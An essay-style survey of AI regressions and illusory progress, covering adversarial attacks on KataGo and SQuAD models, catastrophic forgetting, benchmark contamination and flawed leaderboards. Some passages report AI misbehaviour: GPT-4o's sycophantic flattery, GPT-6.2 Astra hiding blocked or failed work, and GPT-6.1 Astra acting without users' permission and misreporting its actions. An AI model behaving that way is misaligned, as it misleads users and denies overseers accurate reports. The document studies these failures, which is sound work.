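There are two obvious explanations. Perhaps the new photographs were harder. Or perhaps researchers had spent a decade adjusting their models to the old ones, so that part of the apparent progress was never real. (Contamination, where test items get into the training data, would have a similar effect.) If the second explanation were right, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most adjustment. But the order of the models hardly changed, and the newer ones lost slightly less. Accuracy on the new test followed a simple formula:

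new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

According to this formula, a model that scored 60% on the old test would get about 46% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% about 69%. The gap between them grows from 20 points to 22. If the better model had merely adapted to the old test, its advantage should have shrunk. The new test thus confirmed that the field had made real progress, but it also showed that the old scores overstated how well the models would do on slightly different pictures.

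Even the size of the drop is disputed. Recht and colleagues selected photographs partly by how many workers agreed with the label. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that with only a few workers rating each photograph, some unclear ones get high agreement by luck, which made the new set harder than intended. After correcting for this, they estimated that less than a third of the drop remained unexplained.

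The pictures in ObjectNet, a test by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), differed much more from ImageNet's. People photographed objects in their homes at odd angles and in unexpected places, such as a chair lying on its side. Models that did well on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet. A person can still easily recognise a frying pan on a bed, so image recognition was clearly unsolved in 2019 by the standard of reliability on new data.

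Later models recovered most of this loss. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. It matched an older model, ResNet-101, on ImageNet at 76%, but scored 72% on ObjectNet, where ResNet-101 scored 33%. By 2022 Google's CoCa reached 81% on the test by Recht and colleagues and 83% on ObjectNet, without training on ImageNet's examples. Developers of today's general models rarely report either score, so the clearest comparisons are several years old. They suggest that more varied training data largely fixes failures on new data. There has been no comparable recovery in Go, where an attacker can respond to each fix.

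### Reading comprehension

In January 2018, news reports announced that computers could read better than people. The reports were based on SQuAD, a Stanford benchmark in which a system reads a Wikipedia paragraph and picks out the words that answer a question. Systems from Alibaba and Microsoft had matched the reference answer exactly slightly more often than people, who did so 82.3% of the time.

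Half a year earlier, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had shown why such a score could mislead. They tested sixteen systems on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not affect the answer. For a question about the quarterback in one championship game, the added sentence might name the quarterback in another, invented game. The systems' average score fell from 75% to 36%. People lost some accuracy too, but much less. Many of the systems had evidently been looking for a sentence that shared words with the question.

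Stanford's researchers responded in 2018 with a second version of SQuAD, which added over 50,000 questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer. A system that scored 86% on the first version scored only 66% on the second. By 2019 the best systems had passed the human score on the second version too, and researchers have since begun testing language models on much harder tasks.

The same kind of attack still worked on harder problems in 2025. Rajeev and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, added irrelevant remarks to mathematics questions, including one about how much cats sleep. The remarks more than doubled the chance that a reasoning model gave a wrong answer. The models tested are no longer the best available, and a developer can easily train a new one to ignore these remarks, but the experience with KataGo suggests that it would still be vulnerable to new ones.

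### Whether these problems were ever solved

A defender of persistence can reply that none of these problems reopened, because they had never been solved. This is a strong reply. The attack did not change KataGo's weights, and anyone who had known the trick earlier could have used it. The researchers discovered an existing weakness, and no ability disappeared. Likewise, the image models of 2019 did not get worse when researchers tested them on photographs of chairs lying on their sides.

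But if every later failure proves that a problem was never solved, the claim that solved problems stay solved is true by definition, just as a line showing the best score to date cannot fall. The claim is also useless to anyone deciding whether to rely on a system, because without a proof nobody can know whether a problem is solved in this sense, as was the case with Go in 2017.

The claim that solved problems stay solved can be tested if people name the standard and the test in advance. Go programs met the standard "better than the best people in ordinary games" by 2017 and still met it in 2026. They could have failed it, so this is evidence that solutions persist. Before the attacks on KataGo, nobody had established that it was reliable against an opponent trying to exploit it. Many people wrongly inferred this from its strength in ordinary games. The attacks therefore do not show that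 an established solution was lost.

But the reply fails when the problem itself changes. In May 2023 a version of KataGo could defend against the original cyclic attacker, but a few months of further work produced an attacker that beat the same version in nearly half its games. Anyone could have written down the standard "beats the attackers that exist at the time" beforehand, and KataGo met it and then failed it without changing. A spam filter is in the same position, since spammers rewrite their messages once it starts catching them.

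A problem can change even without an opponent. Recht and colleagues limited their new test to photographs from roughly the same years as the old one, because things like cars and mobile phones looked so different after a decade. A model that reliably recognised phones in 2009 would miss many of today's, even if its file were intact. Problems like these stay solved only if somebody keeps updating the solution.

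## When a new model does worse than the one before it

Updating an AI system usually means replacing its model, and the new model can fail at tasks the old one could do. Software engineers call a loss of performance between versions a regression.

### Why a better model still makes new mistakes

Suppose a developer runs an old and a new model on the same test. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an item a negative flip if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, make no difference to the comparison, so

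change in accuracy = positive flips − negative flips,

where both are shares of all test items. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85% and 4% of items are negative flips, then 9% must be positive flips. The new model now fails on 4 of every 80 items that the old one got right, which is one in twenty of its successes. The headline gain of five points would look the same if there had been no negative flips at all.

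A new model can fail on cases the old one got right (negative flips) even when nothing goes wrong in training. Yan and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks that had the same design and training data but started from different random weights. Both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, but on 10.4% of the pictures one was right and the other wrong. Replacing one network with the other would therefore produce negative flips on about 5.2% of the pictures without changing the overall score.

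If the two networks' mistakes were unrelated, the share of negative flips would be the old accuracy times the new error rate, 0.783 × 0.217, or about 17%. The actual share is less than a third of that, because some pictures are hard for both networks. Even when the researchers replaced AlexNet, a network from 2012, with a far more accurate one, 3% of the pictures were negative flips.

A developer who still has the old model can avoid many of these losses. Yan and colleagues penalised the new model during training for departing from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on the items the old model had got right. In one experiment this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging the outputs of many networks cut negative flips further, to 1.70%, but the combined system was about sixteen times as large.

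The same thing can happen to a model's resistance to attack. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates after which an attacker can fool the new model on inputs where the old one was secure. A company replacing its malware detector, for example, needs to test for this separately, because measuring ordinary accuracy won't reveal it.

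### How new training overwrites old skills

Further training can also destroy a skill outright, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to other numbers, then trained it only on adding two. As it learned the new sums, it quickly lost the ability to do the old ones.

Training a network on a new task can make it worse at an old one because it uses the same weights for many tasks. For example, a network might have two inputs, x and y, and two weights, a and b, and output ax + by. In the first task, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the right output is 2. The network solves this with a = 1 and b = 1. In the second task, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right output is 3. Since b is now multiplied by zero, training changes only a, which rises to 3. The network has learned the second task, but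 it now outputs 4 instead of 2 on the first.

The network could have solved both tasks, with a = 3 and b = −1. Training did not find that solution because nothing in the second task penalised mistakes on the first. The usual remedy is to mix old examples into the new training data. That works for skills the developer thinks to include, but a general language model has far more skills than anyone can list.

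Language models go through several rounds of training, so they could forget something in each. But when a score falls, it's often unclear whether the model has lost the skill or stopped using it. That was the main issue in a well-known dispute over GPT-4.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In mid-2023 many users were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older, cheaper GPT-3.5. One test asked the models to think step by step and say whether a number was prime. On 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

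The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four, because it no longer wrote out any working. Its accuracy at counting so-called happy numbers fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and those answers also became very short. But it improved on other tasks, including questions that require combining several facts.

The first version of the paper tested only primes, so the right answer was always yes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two Princeton computer scientists, argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that this made the test misleading. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so a test using only primes made the March version look far better. They judged the two versions equally bad at the task and concluded that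 GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that nobody had shown a loss of ability.

The revised test, with composites included, makes "equally bad" look too strong. A model that always answered "prime" would score 50% on it, and the March version scored 84%. The two results are compatible because the tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, such as 127 × 149. Chen and colleagues drew composites at random, and about 19 in 20 composites of that size have a prime factor below 30. The March version could often spot those, and it recognised 16,450 as composite because the number is even.

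GPT-4 in March had a modest skill that the June version did not display, but the June version may not have lost it. Without the instruction to think step by step, even the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of its success depended on writing out the steps. The June version left out the steps even when asked for them, so we can't tell from the test how well it would have done with them. A change in behaviour is a simpler explanation for the result than a lost skill.

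Narayanan and Kapoor also argued more generally that a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, and that fine-tuning only brings them out or suppresses them. This argument has held up less well. Catastrophic forgetting is a reason to think that fine-tuning can destroy a capability. Reasoning models have since gained much of their skill at mathematics and programming from reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training.

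The distinction matters less to customers, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, because a program built on a model can break in either case. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that after such a change "your whole application that you built on top starts misbehaving".

### When training trades one quality for another

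The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, made up more facts than their predecessor o1. The company reported results from PersonQA, a set of questions about people, in its *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*:

| Model | Correct answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly, because smaller models store less knowledge. But o3 gave more right answers than o1 as well as more wrong ones. If both columns are shares of all questions, as they appear to be, o1 gave no definite answer to about 37% of questions and o3 to about 8%. Out of every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. The share of attempted questions answered correctly fell from 75% to 64%.

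Whether that is a regression depends on how much a mistake matters. A quiz player who isn't penalized for wrong answers should prefer o3, while a journalist checking a biography might prefer o1. The difference was smaller on SimpleQA, a broader set of factual questions, where o3 hallucinated on 51% of questions and o1 on 44%, and their accuracy was almost the same. OpenAI did not know why o3 made so many more claims.

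In the same month, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were using, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked good on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

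OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of these positive results. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. Over the first weekend OpenAI concluded that the update was a mistake, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

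OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention that something had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A chapter of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this fault as "blocker deception".

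Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a report by The New Stack that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen warns that the headline leaves out what Astra was compared with. The doubling could also be a small absolute increase if hidden failures were rare to begin with. OpenAI has substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, but the model itself still has the fault.

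Users complained of a wider decline. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz also judges most of the feedback to be negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do to make the new models "nice to work with". These impressions are weak evidence because unhappy users write more, but they fit a fault that OpenAI itself measured.

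Companies can also discard a faulty successor before releasing it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and then cancelled its release, according to a New York Times story summarised in *OpenAI Reportedly Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's Release Over Deceptive Behavior* (Moon, 2026). *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model acted without users' permission and misreported what it had done. Because customers never get to use cancelled models, counting only released ones underestimates how often training makes something worse.

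### When the model is unchanged but the product gets worse

A product can get worse even when its model's weights stay the same. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium. At high, some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen, and the longer reasoning used up their allowances faster. In Anthropic's tests, results were only slightly worse at medium, but users soon complained that Claude seemed less intelligent. Most never switched back to high, although they could.

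Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two further changes that spring. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, engineers had the program delete Claude's earlier reasoning once. A bug made it delete the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had chosen its actions. In April, Anthropic told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

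None of the three changes affected programmers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models, and the bug was clearly an accident. But Anthropic chose to give up some quality for speed when it lowered the default setting, even if it underestimated how much users would mind.

Faults in the servers caused an earlier decline. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces complaints from August and September 2025 to three bugs that overlapped:

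- **Misrouting.** Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer documents. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour.
- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so that a Thai or Chinese character might turn up in an English answer.
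- **A compiler fault.** The software that translates Claude's calculations for Google's chips sometimes dropped the most probable next word from consideration. An earlier workaround had been hiding this fault, and engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

The average share of requests affected understates what some customers experienced. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and their later messages then tended to go there too. Other users noticed nothing, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

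### Successors that only seem worse

A new model sometimes scores lower than the one before it without being less capable, because the measurement is imprecise. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Its first estimate for GPT-5.2, in February 2026, was about 6.6 hours. Later that month it tested GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls "the most capable agentic coding model to date". Aigazine reports the result as roughly 6.5 hours.

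A difference of a few minutes is too small to be meaningful, given the uncertainty in these estimates. METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. If the estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex is uncertain by the same proportion, its true value could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 hours. Two models tested on the same tasks share some of that error, so a comparison between them is more precise than either estimate alone, but not precise enough to detect a gap of 1 or 2%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also records that in March 2026 the organisation corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements. The comparison is evidence that one update brought no measurable gain on these tasks, but it doesn't show that the update made the model worse.

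### When larger models do worse

Models usually improve when developers make them larger and train them on more data, but on some tasks larger models do worse. This is called inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find such tasks, with prizes of up to $100,000, and reported the results in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). They received 99 submissions and tested them on several families of models, including some that the entrants could not try. Eleven tasks won third prizes, and none won a higher prize.

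People find most of the winning tasks easy. In one, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Small models usually copy the mistake, but larger ones more often correct it because they have learned better what normal sentences look like. In another, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks a question about it, and larger models are more likely to use the usual value.

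In a third task, hindsight neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds when the person placed it. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the prompt first gives examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The final question then describes a good bet that lost or a bad one that won. A model gets this question wrong if the examples have taught it the simpler rule that winning bets are good.

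These findings seemed to imply that even larger models would do worse. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested this on the contest's tasks with PaLM, a Google model trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then rose at the largest size, and on the last it rose throughout.

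Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier distracting task. A small model can do neither, so its answers are close to random. A medium-sized model does the distracting task and so gives the wrong answer more consistently, while a large one does the intended task. They did not test this explanation. The recovery was also often incomplete, and on several tasks the largest model still did no better than the smallest. But adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the decline on all four remaining tasks.

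Performance can also improve with model size and then get worse. McKenzie and colleagues found this on a task in which the model has to ignore instructions hidden in its input. Anyone who had tested only the smaller models would have wrongly predicted further improvement.

Some inverse scaling persists on ordinary benchmarks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did worse than smaller ones on 3.9% to 11.3% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On those problems, the smaller Llama models scored 48 to 68% and the larger ones 41 to 54%. The gap is probably exaggerated, because some of the selected problems are ones on which the larger models did worse only by chance. These results resemble negative flips in that the model that is better overall does worse on a minority of items.

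### When longer reasoning hurts

Letting a reasoning model work for longer does not always help. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a trivial question surrounded by irrelevant detail. A model might read that someone has an apple and an orange, then some probability statements, and then a question about how many fruits there are, to which the answer was always two.

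With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time. As its reasoning got longer, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90%, because it kept returning to irrelevant numbers in the prompt. When the researchers put five distracting statements in the prompt and let the models choose how long to reason, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest.

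The result for R1 is ambiguous because its longer reasoning may have been a symptom of confusion rather than the cause of its mistakes. In another version of the test, the researchers asked for shorter or longer reasoning, and R1 showed no such drop. Claude Opus 4 did worse with longer reasoning in both versions, so the extra length probably did cause its errors.

The effect also depends on the model and the task. When the distraction was computer code, OpenAI's o3 improved as the researchers asked for more reasoning, while Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. It also declined little on the contest tasks that had troubled larger models, so size and long reasoning seem to cause different failures. Gema and colleagues designed their questions to produce failures. In ordinary use, Claude Code users got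 worse results when Anthropic reduced the reasoning. More reasoning helps with most hard work, but it can hurt on easy questions full of distractions.

### How long the losses lasted

The companies' own accounts give dates for seven of these regressions:

| Regression | Began | Developer reversed it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o becomes sycophantic | 24 April 2025 | 28–29 April 2025 | about 5 days |
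| Claude: misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4–16 September 2025 | 30 to 42 days |
| Claude: corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 days |
| Claude: compiler fault | 25 August 2025 | 4–12 September 2025 | 10 to 18 days |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 days |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 days |
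| Claude Code: short answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 days |

The dates for misrouting leave out Amazon's cloud service, where the repair took longer. In all seven cases the developer could still go back to the old model or setting, and noticing the problem and finding its cause took most of the time.

Losses that come with a new generation of models last longer, because going back to the old model would mean giving up the gains too. OpenAI did not withdraw o3 for making up facts, and GPT-6.2 Astra was still on sale in early December 2026. Individual negative flips may never be reversed, since nobody tracks most of them.

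None of these regressions clearly lowered the overall capability of the best AI available. Anyone who disliked the new Claude Code settings could use the same models directly. The 2025 faults affected Claude Opus 4.1, then Anthropic's strongest model, only intermittently, and competitors' frontier models were still on sale. The best AI on the market did get worse when Fable 5 disappeared in June 2026, but a government order caused that, not a bad update.

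The best available performance on a single quality is easier to lose. When o3 replaced o1 in ChatGPT, subscribers lost the model that was less likely to invent facts about people, although developers could still use it for a time. The durations in the table are also probably shorter than typical, because a company can publish an end date only for a regression it has noticed and fixed.

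## Reported gains that disappeared on re-testing

Researchers can report an improvement that a fair comparison would not have found. When a whole field does this for years, the result is illusory progress, a series of published gains that disappear once someone tunes all the methods equally, uses fair baselines (the older methods that a new one has to beat) or tests on fresh data.

Illusory progress makes a plateau look like growth but involves no loss of ability, so it is mainly relevant to the claim that AI advances at a steady pace.

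### Weak baselines

Researchers who work on document search test their methods on fixed collections of documents and queries, many of them from a series of public evaluations called TREC. Because the collections don't change, scores published years apart are comparable. Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, tabulated the scores reported in papers from two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008, without re-running the systems. Researchers had reported improvements in dozens of experiments, often statistically significant ones, but the scores showed no upward trend. Only a handful of the scores beat the best automatic system from the original evaluations.

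Each of those papers could have reported its own experiment correctly. Suppose the best old system scores 0.25 on some collection. One team uses a new technique to raise its system's score from 0.18 to 0.21, and another uses a different technique to go from 0.17 to 0.20. Both gains are real, but neither team has matched the old system, and nobody knows whether either technique would help a system that was already good. In the actual papers, the baselines were often worse than the median system in the original evaluations. *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a shorter account of the survey by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, adds that on one collection a free search program called Terrier beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

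Reviewers let hand-picked comparisons pass because they saw a significant gain over the paper's own baseline and seldom asked about anyone else's results. Those results were hard to look up because the 108 papers in the survey used 83 different test collections. Lin (2018) thought these comparisons would be unlikely to get through review in computational linguistics, where authors copy a table of the best earlier results from paper to paper and add their own. The survey did find continuing improvement on one web-search task, so its method could detect progress.

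In metric learning, researchers train a network to place pictures of the same thing close together, so that a program can find similar images. Many papers reported more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training method from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) trained networks with 14 methods from 2006 to 2019. They used the same starting network and image processing, tuned every method with the same procedure and averaged ten runs of each.

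The trend was almost flat. On bird photographs, the 2006 method came first on the simplest measure, with the closest match showing the right species 68.1% of the time. The best newer methods kept a lead of three or four points on the other two datasets, scoring 85.5% to its 81.8% on cars and 76.2% to its 73.1% on products for sale online.

Much of the rest came from low scores for the old methods. Some of these scores seem to go back to a 2016 paper that computed the contrastive loss on only a small fraction of the available picture pairs. Most later authors cited the low scores instead of rerunning the old method, so a reviewer who checked other papers would have found the same numbers. Some authors also gave their own method a better starting network. One widely cited 2017 paper used a network that matched 48.7% of the birds before any metric learning, while its competitors had used one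 that matched 41.1%.

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products to each user, had a similar problem. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 papers that proposed neural networks for this purpose, published at four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018. They could reproduce only seven, even after asking the original authors for code and data. They compared those seven, run with the settings from the original papers, with simple alternatives that they had tuned carefully, such as recommending whatever similar users had liked.

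Six of the seven neural methods often lost to simple ones. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everybody worked best. It put an item the user had chosen among the top five suggestions 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural network. The seventh, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10 to 20%, but on some measures it only matched a linear method from 2011. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

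The errors survived review partly because authors compared new neural networks with older ones. One of the seven consistently beat an earlier network, but in most tests neither beat the best simple method. Few papers explained how the authors had tuned the baselines, and most datasets appeared in only one or two papers.

### Tuning on the test

Researchers hold back part of their data, the test set, to measure how well a finished system handles cases it has not seen. The measurement is fair only if they don't use the test set to make choices about the system. During training, a network's accuracy on the test set rises and falls from round to round, so the best score from all the rounds is partly luck. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the round using a third portion of the data, the validation set, and then using the test set once.

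Most metric learning papers had no validation set, according to Musgrave and colleagues. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found the same fault in two of the seven recommender systems, but only by reading the code, which reviewers rarely do.

The strangest case Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found was a system called SpectralCF. It beat the best simple method by about 50% on the training and test split its developers had published, but that test data contained far more of the most popular items than a random split would produce. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues used a random split, as the original paper described, SpectralCF did worse than every personalised alternative and about as well as a list of the most popular items. They asked its developers for an explanation and received none.

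Gains from years of work on one test are sometimes real. The best image-recognition models on ImageNet were still the best when researchers tested them on new photographs, although all their scores fell.

### Picking the best of many attempts

Luck can inflate a score even when the test is sound. Suppose a company tests several equally good versions of a model, and each score has a normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ. On average, the best of two scores will be 0.56σ too high, the best of ten about 1.5σ, and the best of 27 about 2σ.

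The last case resembles what happened on Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to see how much luck was involved. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard deviation of about 10. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high. For comparison, fewer than 25 points separated the top four companies in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report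 2026*.

This estimate has two weaknesses. Real versions differ in quality, so a company that picks the highest-scoring one may also be picking a better model. And a lucky early score should matter less as the published model collects more votes.

Companies on the site also receive users' questions. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. The model had become better at pleasing Arena users, a real skill but a narrower one than the ranking suggests. Several members of the team disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena.

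Small tests make lucky runs more likely. The AIME, an American mathematics competition that developers often use to test reasoning models, has 30 questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine small models 20 times each and found that a model's score typically varied by 5 to 15 points between runs. Running the same model on a different type of computer could shift the score by up to 8 points.

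They then re-tested many published training methods under one set of conditions, averaging ten runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, as they did for one of the starting models, an average of ten has one of only 4.8/√10, or about 1.5. The 2025 exam served as a source of fresh questions, since many of the developers had used the 2024 exam to measure their progress. Four of the results show how differently the methods fared:

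| Method | 2024 exam, before and after training | 2025 exam, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 (reinforcement learning) | 28.7% → 28.9% | 22.3% → 21.3% |
| LIMR (reinforcement learning) | 20.7% → 30.7% | 8.7% → 7.8% |
| DeepScaleR (reinforcement learning) | 28.7% → 37.0% | 22.3% → 30.3% |
| OpenThinker (imitating worked solutions) | 12.3% → 30.5% | 7.3% → 26.0% |

The gains of 10 to 15% reported for the Open-RS models on several tests disappeared on re-testing. LIMR's gain was real on the old exam but did not carry over to the 2025 exam. The 2025 exam was harder, and a score of 8% means only two or three right answers, so a modest improvement might not have shown up. But OpenThinker started even lower and still improved a great deal. DeepScaleR's gain held up on both exams, and most of the methods that trained models to imitate worked solutions also did well on the new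 questions.

### Contaminated and faulty coding tests

A model can also do well on a test because the questions, or close copies of them, were in its training data. This contamination is hard to avoid when a benchmark is built from public sources. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real requests for changes to public software projects. The model reads the request and the existing code and writes a change, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed every task, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

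One reason was contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to question three other models about the benchmark's tasks. All three could recall some of the original fixes or descriptions, and Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to reproduce both. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Some of the 31 solutions may not have come from memory, but contamination could easily account for a gain of that size.

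The other reason was that many of the hidden tests rejected correct work. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an OpenAI model often failed and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). One test, for instance, required a function name that the request never mentioned. If no model could pass those 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. A slowdown near 81% is therefore poor evidence that the models had stopped improving.

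OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's audit, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some of the tests are too strict, as before, but others are so lenient that incomplete work passes. An independent check of 100 random tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that lenient tests were the most common fault.

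In eight months, the pass rate of frontier models on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. The broken tasks cannot explain all of that rise. In the worst case, the models passed only sound tasks at the start and every broken task by the end. Sound tasks make up 70% of the benchmark, so the pass rate on them would still have more than doubled, from 33% (23.3/70) to 72% ((80.3 − 30)/70). Contamination could also have inflated the pass rate, but OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases on this benchmark than on the old one.

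Mistakes in answer keys have the opposite effect, because they mark right answers as wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that a check of 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, found 63 wrong keys. That many errors hardly matter when models score 60%, but they can change the ranking when the best models are within a point of each other.

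Moritz Hardt, who has written a book about benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Leaderboard operators would have to publish audit results, any requirements the tests assume but do not state, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaned-up version of the benchmark.

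### Results that re-testing cannot explain away

The re-tests weaken claims about particular methods in particular subfields. In metric learning, training still raised accuracy on the bird photographs from 51% to as much as 68%, but the advantage of newer training methods over older ones mostly disappeared. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested models far smaller than frontier models, so their results do not show that reasoning gains at the frontier aren't real. Researchers also tend to re-test fields they already suspect, and a few bad cases can't establish how common the problem is across AI.

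Weak baselines, lucky runs and contamination cannot explain away the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean community certified in November 2026. A computer-checked proof has no baseline, it is valid however many failed attempts came before it, and a model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had found. Publishing only successes does hide the failures, so one proof is evidence of what a model can do, perhaps with expert help, but not of how often it succeeds.

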